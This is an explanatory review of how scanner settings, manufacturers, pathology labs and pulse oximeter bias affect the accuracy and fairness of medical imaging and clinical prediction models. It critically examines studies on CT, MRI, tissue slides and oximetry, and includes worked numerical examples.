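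Soliman also argues that detection at 5 mm depends on where a nodule lies relative to the slices. If so, two patients with identical nodules and settings would have different chances of detection. Sensitivity was 79.5% for nodules about halfway between the two extremes of position and 61.9% for those lying almost evenly across two slices. The evidence is thin. Nodules centred on a slice also had low sensitivity (65.9%), which averaging doesn't predict. At 1 mm, where position should hardly matter, sensitivity varied even more between the position groups, from 78.5% to 98.5%. Soliman states that the confidence intervals at 5 mm did not overlap, but the reported intervals do (54.4% to 71.9% and 69.9% to 87.7%), and chance could account for the whole pattern.

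### Reading the settings from the pixels

To check whether its scans match those used to test a model, a hospital could start with the file header. CT and MRI images come in a standard format called DICOM, which has fields for details including the scanner, kernel and slice thickness.

Each manufacturer uses its own kernel names in these fields, so software needs a translation table to compare them. The list of smooth kernels in *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) includes "B40f" and "Br36d" for Siemens, "STANDARD" and "SOFT" for GE, and "FC01" for Toshiba. According to Avci and colleagues, header data in large archives are often incomplete or inconsistent, and staff enter some of them by hand. Their system learns which headers normally go with which MRI images, so it can flag a scan whose header and appearance don't match.

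Soliman tried to do without the header by calculating four features from small patches of the image:

- the amount of noise
- the sharpness of edges
- the ratio of fine detail to coarse detail
- the correlation between neighbouring pixels

A sharp kernel leaves more fine noise in the image, which makes neighbouring pixels differ, so it lowers the last feature and raises the others. Together, the four features distinguished soft from sharp reconstructions of real patients' scans with an AUC of about 0.95.

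Soliman also tested the four features on scans of a phantom. Some images were reconstructed with the traditional method and others with an iterative method, which refines the image repeatedly to reduce noise. The kernel field was "STANDARD" for both, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. The four features distinguished them with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, depending on how strongly the iterative method was applied.

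The study's title describes these effects as "invisible to DICOM metadata", which is an overstatement. The phantom images had the same kernel label because they were made with the same kernel. They differed in reconstruction method, which the kernel field is not meant to record but another field might. The patient images were made with kernels that had different names, B30f and B80f, so a hospital could have told them apart by reading the header. The fingerprint is most useful when the header is missing, is wrong or omits something that changes the image.

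Measurements that work on every scanner brand would also help. Soliman took 737 nodules with soft and sharp reconstructions from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba, trained a classifier to recognise the kernel type on three brands at a time, and tested it on the fourth. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.98, about as good as when the training data included that brand. However, this classifier used the nodule detector's internal features, so it is still unknown whether the four simple pixel features work equally well on an unfamiliar brand.

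Soliman argues that hospitals need such a check in addition to monitoring results, as professional guidelines now recommend. When a nodule detector starts to disagree with radiologists more often, hospital staff would have reason to look at the scanner settings if the fingerprint has changed, and at the patients if it hasn't. As with the site signatures in X-rays, though, a detectable change in the images doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

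### Seven data sets divided by manufacturer

Scanners from different manufacturers differ in more than kernel, dose and slice thickness. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured the combined effect of these differences in seven public data sets (four of CT scans, two of MRI scans and one of chest X-rays). The tasks included finding kidney tumours and judging the stage of breast cancers.

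They divided each data set into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a model on each group, and tested both models on new patients from each. They repeated everything ten times with different random splits. The table summarises how AUC changed when a model was tested on scans from the other group instead of its own.

| Type of scan | Comparisons | Average drop in AUC | Largest drop | Comparisons with no drop |
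|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 7 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 2 |
| X-ray | 2 | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0 |
| MRI | 4 | 0.097 | 0.286 | 1 |

(The article mentions 14 comparisons but gives figures for 13.)

Guo and colleagues suggest that performance dropped most on MRI because its settings are less standardised than CT's and affect contrast more directly. This is plausible given how the two kinds of scanner work, but the figures support it only weakly. The MRI average depends heavily on one prostate model, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about the same as guessing. Without that model, the average MRI drop is 0.034, close to the CT figure. It is also unclear which prostate model failed, because the main results show the drop in the model trained on Siemens scans, while the supplement says the Siemens model transferred well.

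The two CT comparisons with no drop both came from a data set of throat cancers, where models predicted whether a tumour was linked to human papillomavirus. The MRI comparison with no drop is less reassuring. A breast cancer model trained on Siemens scans had an AUC of 0.791 on Siemens patients and 0.796 on GE patients. But the model trained on GE scans reached 0.836 on the same GE patients and only 0.764 on the Siemens patients. This suggests that the GE patients were easier to classify, which hid a loss of about 0.04 from training on a different manufacturer's scans. The results varied by around 0.1 between runs, so the loss is uncertain, but the example shows how differences between patients can hide a scanner's effect as well as exaggerate it.

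The drops occurred even though Guo and colleagues had already rescaled every image to a standard mean and spread, a common precaution. Adding random noise to the training images never improved results on the other manufacturer's scans.

### Prostate MRI at 13 centres

De Almeida, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) studied prostate MRI alone in a much larger study, *Impact of Scanner Manufacturer, Endorectal Coil Use, and Clinical Variables*. They used 5,478 cases from 13 centres to train models that predict how aggressive a prostate cancer is, with separate models trained on Siemens, Philips and GE scans and one on all the scans together.

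They also treated GE scans made with an endorectal coil as a separate group. The coil is a receiving antenna placed in the rectum, next to the prostate. It greatly strengthens the signal but makes the tissue nearest to it unevenly bright (*Noise-Compensated, Bias-Corrected Diffusion Weighted Endorectal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2015).

Models did better on the kind of scan they had trained on, by an average of 0.05 in AUC. The best model, trained and tested on all manufacturers, reached only 0.73, so a loss of 0.05 is more than a fifth of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Adding age, blood test results and the radiologist's score did not help. De Almeida says in *The brand effect* (2025), published by the Champalimaud Foundation, which led the work, that more training data from one brand did not improve results on another. Training on all brands together made the model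 more reliable across them, although scans with an endorectal coil remained difficult.

The centres had different patients as well as different machines, so the 0.05 can't be attributed to the scanners alone. *External Validation of a Previously Developed Deep Learning-based Prostate Lesion Detection Algorithm* (Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the scan. It covered 201 men who had an MRI elsewhere and then another at the researchers' own institution, the US National Cancer Institute. The same software detected 56.0% of 375 suspicious areas on the institute's scans but only 39.7% on the outside ones. For areas with clinically significant cancer, it detected 79% on the institute's scans and 61% on the outside ones.

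Even this comparison isn't perfectly fair. Half the men waited more than 182 days between scans, and some tumours may have grown in that time. A radiologist had also read the institute's scans as part of the men's care. If the list of suspicious areas came from that reading, it favoured the institute's scans, because the radiologist had already been able to see those areas on them. But image quality seems to have mattered too, since the software found more suspicious areas on outside scans with better diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue.

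Settings for these diffusion images vary widely. The review *Current Applications and Future Directions of Artificial Intelligence in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test across 34 combinations of b-values, which control how strongly the image responds to water movement. A model that detected suspicious areas had an AUC of 0.73 overall but 0.49 in the least favourable group. After the researchers used a generative model to adapt the images, the AUC in that group rose to 0.76.

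Some software works well across different scanners. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) tested a commercial product at several hospitals with machines from more than one manufacturer. The product's AUC was at least 0.83 at every site, regardless of the scanner's age or magnetic field strength.

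## Tissue slides: laboratory and scanner traces in pathology models

A pathology laboratory alters the specimen before any machine scans it, so the laboratory's practices affect the image, whereas a CT scan leaves the patient unchanged whatever settings the staff choose.

After a doctor removes a piece of tissue, technicians soak it in formalin to stop it decaying, embed it in wax and shave off slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The slices are almost transparent, so the technicians stain them, usually with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the whole slide at high magnification.

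Laboratories differ at every step of preparing a slide. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) list differences in the chemicals and timing used to preserve the tissue, the thickness of the slices, the staining procedure and the batch of dye. Scanners add differences in colour, resolution, file compression and image processing.

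A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into small square patches. A pathology foundation model is a large network that turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train it on patches from thousands or millions of slides without using diagnoses, for example by adjusting it to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same patch. Other teams then train small models on the embeddings for tasks such as detecting or grading a cancer.

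Many small models share one foundation model, so a trace of the laboratory in its embeddings can affect all of them. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain that foundation model training picks up any structure that recurs in the images, and a laboratory's staining recurs just as tissue types do. Developers might hope that training on enough slides from enough laboratories would make the network ignore differences in staining.

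### Ten models and their nearest neighbours

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches showed five types of cancer and came from five medical centres. For each patch, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its nearest neighbours. They then defined a robustness index:

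robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

The index is the ratio of the two counts, each summed over all patches. An index above 1 means cancer type influences which patches end up close together more than the centre does.

Suppose a breast cancer patch from centre A has these ten neighbours:

| | Centre A | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5 | 1 |
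| Other cancers | 3 | 1 |

If six neighbours have the same type of cancer and eight come from the same centre, the index is 6/8 = 0.75. Phikon-v2, the least robust of the ten models, scored 0.74. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one above 1.

The index needs to be read alongside a model's accuracy. In this data set, a network that produced random numbers would also score about 1, because a random neighbour has a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and the same chance of sharing the centre.

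The researchers also ran the source-prediction test described earlier for X-rays. From the embeddings, a simple classifier identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83% accuracy. The paper does not say whether patches from one slide could appear in both the training and test data, which would inflate these figures.

Their analysis of errors doesn't have this problem. They used a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and looked at the neighbours responsible for each mistake. These neighbours show a different cancer from the misclassified patch, so they can't come from the same slide. If the centre had no influence, one in five would come from the same centre as that patch. The share was higher in every model, and above 95% for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2. The classifier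 could therefore label a colon cancer patch "breast cancer" because it resembled breast cancer patches from the same centre.

Traces can also differ between slides from one hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on nine prostate slides from one Dutch centre. Between 55% and 64% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide, compared with 11% expected by chance. Each slide came from a different patient, so some of this clustering probably reflects the patients' biology rather than staining.

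### Do more training data remove the trace?

PathoROB, a larger test that followed, used about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, all 20 foundation models tested had robustness deficits. Classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a model confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

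PathoROB uses a different version of the robustness index. It ignores neighbours that match in both disease and centre, because they don't reveal which of the two made the patches similar. The new index is

same disease, other centre ÷ (same disease, other centre + other disease, same centre)

In the example above, the index is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. It ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 disease and centre have equal influence. Ebbert and Della Corte report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that robustness correlated with the amount of training data at 0.692.

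The table shows this association more clearly by combining the number of training slides from Thiringer and colleagues with the other figures from Grisi and colleagues. It covers Camelyon, the part of PathoROB in which each patch shows either a tumour or normal tissue.

| Model | Training slides | Robustness index | Centre correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.806 | 95.7% |
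| Virchow | 1.5 million | 0.751 | 94.4% |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 0.664 | 97.8% |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.659 | 96.5% |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.515 | 98.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | about 170,000 | 0.375 | 99.0% |
| UNI | about 100,000 | 0.108 | 99.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.019 | 99.9% |

The index rises with every increase in training data, but the centre remains easy to identify. More data seem to make disease more prominent in the embeddings without removing signs of the laboratory.

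The extra data may not be the cause, since the models trained on more slides also tend to be larger and newer. Other models did well with less data. CONCH, which was trained on about 20,000 slides and then on 1.2 million images with captions, scored 0.662. H0-mini, a small network trained to imitate H-optimus-0, scored 0.741, higher than H-optimus-0 itself. A network trained only on everyday photographs scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models.

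Training on slides from many hospitals isn't enough either. Phikon and Midnight-12k were both trained only on TCGA, which draws on more than 140 institutions. On Camelyon, Phikon scored 0.009 and Midnight-12k scored 0.478, so the training method must matter a great deal.

Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the index. A patch contributes only if at least one of its nearest neighbours matches in disease or centre but not both. On Camelyon, between 10% and 46% of patches contributed, depending on the model, so the models were scored on different patches. The researchers therefore devised a measure that covers every patch by comparing its average distance to two groups: the five nearest patches with the same disease from other centres, and the five nearest with another disease from the same centre. The ranking of models stayed much the same. But even with Virchow2, 12.9% of patches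 were no closer to the first group than to the second, and a median or pooled score can hide such patches.

### The same slides on several scanners

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. The team scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients in Erbil, Iraq, on three scanners, one of them a cheap compact model. They tested three systems, two built on the foundation models UNI and Virchow2 and one trained from start to finish for prostate cancer. All three had been trained to grade cancers on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides.

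The researchers measured agreement between scanners with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the cancer grade, which runs from benign to 5, the average kappa was 0.905 for UNI, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.956 for the specialised system. The systems also agreed with pathologists about as well as pathologists agreed with each other (0.801 and 0.799), although this comparison used only 59 slides.

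A weighted kappa gives little weight to small disagreements because it weights each one by the square of the number of grades between the two results. Confusing grades 2 and 3 counts as 1, while confusing benign tissue with grade 5 counts as 25. With the mix of grades in this study, the kappa would still be about 0.93 if half of the slides changed by one grade between two scanners. In fact, most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the differences were of one grade.

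Thiringer and colleagues found less consistency when they scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners. They tested 14 networks, 13 of them pathology models, by training classifiers on each network's embeddings of TCGA slides. The classifiers predicted a tumour's grade and whether it had certain receptors, which help doctors choose drugs. The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, as they did at the invented hospital B. Agreement between the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 on a kappa that counts near misses as full disagreements.

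The different kappas may explain part of the contrast with the Iraqi study. The amount of labelled training data may also matter, since the Stockholm team trained its classifiers on at most 825 patients. Thiringer and colleagues found that the classifiers' decisions were somewhat more stable than expected from the embeddings, so training on a task can reduce a scanner's influence.

The Stockholm results also cast some doubt on whether more training data makes a model less sensitive to the scanner. For each slide, the researchers looked for the most similar embedding among all the slides scanned on another machine. Between a Grundium scanner and a Philips one, CONCHv1.5 correctly matched 81.8% of slides to their other scan, while Phikon-v2 matched only 25.8%. Virchow2, which had the most training data, was among the worst at keeping the same neighbours across all five scanners. This is compatible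 with its high score in PathoROB, which tests whether a tumour stays close to other tumours. All the Stockholm slides showed breast cancer, so a model could keep them well apart from normal tissue and still change which of them were most similar to each other.

### Why a rescan is an easier test

Like the CT scans reconstructed with two kernels, a rescanned slide keeps the patient the same. It also keeps the preservation, cutting and staining the same, whereas slides from two hospitals usually differ in all of these. (In Erbil, the old stains had faded, so technicians cut and stained fresh slides from the stored tissue, which probably made the staining more uniform.)

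The Japanese data set PLISM lets researchers compare the effects of staining and scanning. It contains 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested how often seven foundation models could find the matching piece of tissue among 256 candidates. The models succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner changed and in 56% to 83% when the stain changed. Staining therefore seems to alter the embeddings more than scanning does. Part of the gap may be due to the tissue, because a slice can't be stained twice in this way. The researchers had to compare neighbouring slices, which contain slightly different cells.

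Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their staining, so a model can use the staining as a shortcut, as the X-ray models did with the scanner. Rescanning the slides can't reveal this, because every patient's slide goes through every scanner. The comparison with pathologists in Erbil can't reveal it either, because all the slides came from one hospital.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, ran controlled tests of staining and found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

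### Correcting the colour

Stain normalisation tries to make slides from different laboratories look alike before a model processes them. It relies on the fact that dyes absorb light, and that the absorption of two dyes adds up when measured on a logarithmic scale:

absorption = amount of hematoxylin × its colour + amount of eosin × its colour

A common version, the Macenko method, estimates the colours of both dyes from the image and calculates how much of each dye is in every pixel. It then rescales these amounts to a standard range and rebuilds the image using standard colours. *Domain generalisation challenges in breast cancer molecular classification using foundation models* describes a standard based on about 50,000 patches from 450 TCGA slides.

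Rescaling a slide's colors can correct a slide that spent too long in eosin, but not one that is blurred or heavily compressed. It can also remove information. Nuclei may be dark because a laboratory uses a lot of hematoxylin or because the cells are cancerous, and rescaling could lighten them in either case.

Ebbert and Della Corte report that, in PathoROB, combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across medical centres. BIFOLD says such corrections reduce hospital-related errors substantially but not completely.

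Developers can also alter the staining to see whether a model's results change. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose simulating specific, measured staining conditions so that developers can link a drop in performance to a particular property of the stain.

### Correcting the numbers with ComBat

Harmonisation can also work on measurements taken from an image, including the numbers in an embedding. The best-known method is ComBat, which statisticians first developed for gene data. It assumes that each measurement has the form

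value = mean + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × residual

The mean is the average over all sites. Covariates are known biological variables, such as age or diagnosis, whose effects the method should preserve. The site shift and site scale correspond to a and b in the earlier equation for two ways of measuring BMI. The residual is what remains, including differences between individual patients.

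ComBat estimates these terms from the data, then removes the site's shift and scale:

harmonised value = mean + covariate effects + residual

Suppose the mean is 50, a patient's age adds 3, and the site has a shift of 6 and a scale of 1.5. If the patient's value is 65, the residual is (65 − 50 − 3 − 6)/1.5 = 4, and the harmonised value is 50 + 3 + 4 = 57.

Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, applied ComBat to 2,108 brain MRI scans from 58 sites. They measured the thickness of the brain's outer layer at thousands of points. Before ComBat, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points, after allowing for age, sex, diagnosis and a genetic risk factor. After ComBat, it differed at less than 0.5%. The share of points where the spread of values differed fell from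 52% to under 4%.

These results show that ComBat removed the differences it is designed to remove, but they don't show that the harmonised scans are better for diagnosis. ComBat also left large outliers at some points. The researchers' own version, which accounts for each point's location in the brain, fitted the data better.

### When disease and hospital coincide

ComBat can separate a site's effect from a disease only if each site has patients with and without the disease. Suppose one number in an embedding averages 50 in healthy tissue and 60 in cancer. Hospital A's staining adds 6 to it, and hospital B's adds nothing. All 100 patients at A have cancer and all 100 at B are healthy, so the number averages 66 at A and 50 at B.

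If ComBat is not given the diagnosis, it treats the whole difference of 16 as a site effect and moves both averages to 58. This removes the effect of the staining, but also the 10 points that came from the cancer, so the number no longer helps to detect the disease.

Adding the diagnosis as a covariate doesn't separate the cancer effect from the staining effect. A cancer effect of 10 and a staining effect of 6 fit the data no better than 16 and 0, or 0 and 16. More patients of the same kind wouldn't help, because every cancer patient would still come from A.

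A small overlap between the groups changes this. Suppose A has 90 patients with cancer and 10 without, and B has 10 with cancer and 90 without. The table shows the average in each group.

| Group | Original | Harmonised without diagnosis | Harmonised with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cancer (90) | 66 | 59 | 63 |
| A, healthy (10) | 56 | 49 | 53 |
| B, cancer (10) | 60 | 67 | 63 |
| B, healthy (90) | 50 | 57 | 53 |

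If ComBat isn't given the diagnosis, it removes the entire 14-point difference between the hospitals' averages. Cancer patients then average only 3.6 points higher than healthy patients, instead of 10, and healthy patients at B have almost the same values as cancer patients at A. If ComBat is given the diagnosis, it can compare patients with the same diagnosis at both hospitals, find the staining effect of 6 and keep the cancer effect of 10. However, this estimate depends heavily on the 10 healthy patients at A and the 10 cancer patients at B.

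Using the diagnosis is also difficult because a new patient doesn't have one yet. Developers can estimate a hospital's shift from earlier patients and subtract it from later patients' data, but a new hospital must first supply data from some patients with known diagnoses. Otherwise, developers have to assume that the disease is equally common at both hospitals, as with realigned mammography scores.

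Each site code in TCGA stands for one combination of institution and cancer type, so the code predicts the cancer type perfectly. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely remove a centre's influence from finished embeddings without bias, because patients differ between centres and the same numbers may carry information about both the centre and its patients.

### Training on matched slides

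Contrastive fine-tuning avoids much of this problem by comparing images of the same tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* applied it to seven foundation models using PLISM. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 places in the tissue.
2. Run the resulting 1,800 patches through the network.
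3. Adjust the network so that each patch's embedding moves closer to that of the same place under the other combination, and away from those of the other 899 places.

All 900 candidates for a match have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the network can't use either to find the right one. Disease can't correlate with the scanner, because every piece of tissue appears under every combination of stain and scanner. The method adds adjustable weights equal to less than 5% of the original network and leaves the original network unchanged.

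All seven models became more robust. Phikon-v2's average PathoROB index rose from 0.470 to 0.836, and Virchow2's from 0.861 to 0.909. After at most 200 fine-tuning steps, Phikon-v2 was almost as robust as the original Virchow2, which was trained on more than 50 times as many slides. A small set of well-matched images may improve robustness more than millions of additional slides. The gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each fine-tuned model to keep.

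Other tests provide more independent evidence. Across 38 classification tasks from another cancer collection, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, but calibration got worse in four of the seven models on a separate set of tests.

Other teams have reported similar gains. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and found no loss of performance elsewhere. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used matched scans while training a model to predict a lung cancer mutation, which made its predictions more consistent across scanners and raised the AUC. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) left the foundation model unchanged and used other regions of the same slide to estimate the scanner's effect. This reduced the distance between embeddings of the same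 tissue on different scanners by 16% to 39%.

The contrastive study did find one consistent loss, on a set of TCGA images where accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The models may have lost useful biological information, or they may have lost a shortcut based on the link between hospital and cancer type. PathoROB's own TCGA images balance hospitals and cancer types, which removes that link, and accuracy on them changed by between −1.5 and +0.9 points. A lost shortcut is therefore the likelier explanation, although the two sets of images involve different tasks.

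## Pulse oximeters: an instrument that errs differently by skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. On average, it overestimates blood oxygen more in Black patients than in White patients. Its errors can therefore differ between two patients in the same ward, whereas staining and scanning differ from one hospital to another. Pulse oximeter readings set off alarms, guide treatment and feed models that predict which patients will get worse.

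### How light becomes an oxygen reading

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it is loaded with oxygen. Skin and bone absorb light too, but by a nearly constant amount, whereas the amount of arterial blood in the finger rises with every heartbeat. For each colour, the device therefore divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then compares the two colours:

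R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A common textbook formula approximates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, as 110 − 25R. An R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and an R of 1 gives 85%. Manufacturers fit a more exact curve to readings from volunteers whose blood they test at the same time.

Skin pigment can shift R slightly away from the manufacturer's curve, because the red light covers a narrow band of wavelengths and pigment absorbs some of them more than others. If pigment absorbed them all equally, it would reduce the pulsing and steady parts by the same proportion, and R would stay the same. Dark skin also lets less light through, so noise has a larger effect. The FDA's online guide *Pulse Oximeters* also lists poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, smoking and nail polish as influences on the reading.

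Staff check a reading by taking blood from an artery and measuring its oxygen saturation directly, ideally with a laboratory instrument called a CO-oximeter. Hidden hypoxaemia means that the arterial blood is low in oxygen while the oximeter reading looks acceptable. Researchers usually count an arterial saturation below 88% as low, but they disagree about which oximeter readings count as acceptable.

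### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) compared the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays with an oximeter reading from the previous five minutes, using five US databases that mostly cover intensive care. They counted any oximeter reading of 88% or more as acceptable. Hidden hypoxaemia occurred in 6.8% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, 4.9% of White patients and 4.8% of Asian patients. They give no confidence intervals, but the group sizes imply a margin of about 0.3 percentage points either way for Black patients and 0.2 for White patients.

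The gap was wider among patients with readings of 93% to 96%, where 10.9% of Black patients had hidden hypoxaemia, compared with 6.5% of White patients. The risk reached 5% at a reading of 94% in White patients, but at a reading of 97% in Black patients.

Most hospital patients are not in intensive care. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, studied general wards in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. They used 30,039 pairs of measurements taken within ten minutes of each other. After they adjusted for age, sex, illnesses and the reading itself, hidden hypoxaemia was 4.0 percentage points more common in Black patients than in White patients (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3). The gap was 4.6 points among pairs taken within two minutes, so changes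 in the patient between measurements don't explain it.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 studies, including these two. Hidden hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (1.47 to 1.90), and 1.39 times as common in patients of other races and ethnicities (1.19 to 1.64).

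| Source | Acceptable reading | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Valbuena and colleagues | 92% or more | 19.6% (18.6–20.6) | 15.6% (15.0–16.1) |
| Parr and colleagues | varied by study | 9.5% (4.7–18.3) | 6.4% (3.3–11.8) |

The average errors behind these figures are small. In the pooled data, oximeters read an average of 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients. But individual errors varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points in Black patients and 3.8 in White patients. If errors follow a bell curve and a patient's true saturation is 86%, the chance of a reading of at least 92% is 14% with the figures for Black patients and 7% with those for White patients. About half of that difference comes from the wider scatter of errors in Black patients, although the estimates of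 scatter are imprecise.

### Who gets the blood test

These studies cover only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial sample. In the five databases, doctors ordered a sample during 5.6% of White patients' hospital stays and 2.8% of Black patients'. On the veterans' wards, they ordered fewer than two for every 1,000 days on which a patient had an oximeter reading. Doctors probably test when something seems wrong, so we can't conclude that one in six ward patients with a good reading is actually short of oxygen. Valbuena and colleagues nevertheless applied their rates to all 54 million acceptable readings and estimated 573,000 extra cases of hidden hypoxaemia among Black patients over seven years. That number depends on untested patients resembling tested ones, which seems unlikely.

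Selective testing less easily explains the gap between the groups. Valbuena and colleagues argue that it could produce the gap only if doctors were better at spotting hidden hypoxaemia in Black patients while testing them less often. This argument isn't conclusive, because Black patients might have to be sicker before anyone orders the test. Laboratory studies avoid the problem by testing everyone's blood, and according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), they also suggest that some oximeters are less accurate on dark skin, especially when oxygen is low.

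Recorded race is also a poor stand-in for skin pigment. Skin tone varies widely within each group of people who identify as Black or Hispanic, so a comparison by race can hide large errors in people with the darkest skin. It can also pick up differences unrelated to pigment, such as differences in circulation.

### Two patients and one alarm

On the veterans' wards, oximeters read 2.3 percentage points too high on average for White patients and 4.0 points too high for Black patients. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient both have a true saturation of 87%, and each has the average error for their group. The oximeter shows 89% for the White patient and 91% for the Black patient. An alarm set to sound below 90% would go off only for the White patient.

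A predictive model can make the same mistake less visibly. Suppose its estimated odds of deterioration rise by 15% for every point the oxygen reading falls, and the White patient's predicted risk is 20%. If the two patients are otherwise identical, the Black patient's predicted risk is about 16%. With a threshold of 18%, the software flags only the White patient.

Raising the alarm threshold for everyone would work if the error were the same for all patients. Because the error varies, an alarm at 92% would catch the second patient but would also sound for many people whose readings were nearly right.

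Parr and colleagues describe a study by Fawzy and colleagues (2023) of patients admitted with COVID-19 at 186 US hospitals. Some patients had an arterial saturation below 94%, low enough to need treatment, but an oximeter reading above 94%. The odds of this were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (1.23 to 1.72). Patients whose need went unrecognised were somewhat less likely to get treatment, though the study found no clear difference in deaths.

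### Why more patients do not repair the sensor

When a model works badly for one group, the usual remedy is to collect more data from that group. This helps if the model has seen too few such patients, but it doesn't correct the oximeter's error, because the new readings come from the same kind of device.

The problem is worst when the oximeter also supplies the label, the answer that the model learns to predict. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom truly have low oxygen, and a developer labels a patient "low" if the oximeter reads below 90%. The oximeter detects 80 of the 100 in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B, with no false alarms. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will miss 20 patients in group A and 40 in group B. It will also predict low oxygen in 8% of group A and 6% of group B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

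If the developer doubles group B to 2,000 patients, 200 of them will have low oxygen and the oximeter will detect 120, so the model will still miss 40% of those with low oxygen. External validation at a new hospital won't reveal this if that hospital's labels also come from oximeters that err in the same way, because the model would score perfectly against those labels in both groups.

Labels from arterial blood avoid the oximeter's error, but they exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. A model trained on these labels and given each patient's skin tone could learn to subtract the average error, but it couldn't remove the variation around that average. Among veterans with two pairs of measurements on the same day, when the first showed no hidden hypoxaemia, the second showed it in 6.5% of Black patients and 2.5% of White patients, so even a patient's earlier result doesn't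 reliably predict the next. For much the same reason, Parr and colleagues doubt that a fixed correction for skin tone would work well.

### The effect on a trained model

Labels can also depend indirectly on the oximeter. Doctors grade lung failure by the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. If nobody has taken a blood sample, researchers often estimate the pressure from the oximeter reading, so any error in the reading affects the grade.

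*Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* (Ren, Zupetic and colleagues, 2022) trained models to estimate arterial oxygen pressure from the oximeter reading and two ventilator settings, using data from 20,198 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. The neural network's root mean square error was 88.7 mmHg for Black patients and 84.6 mmHg for White patients. Both errors are large because oxygen pressure can keep rising long after saturation nears 100%. Among patients with readings below 97%, the errors were 72.1 mmHg for Black patients and 67.8 mmHg for White patients.

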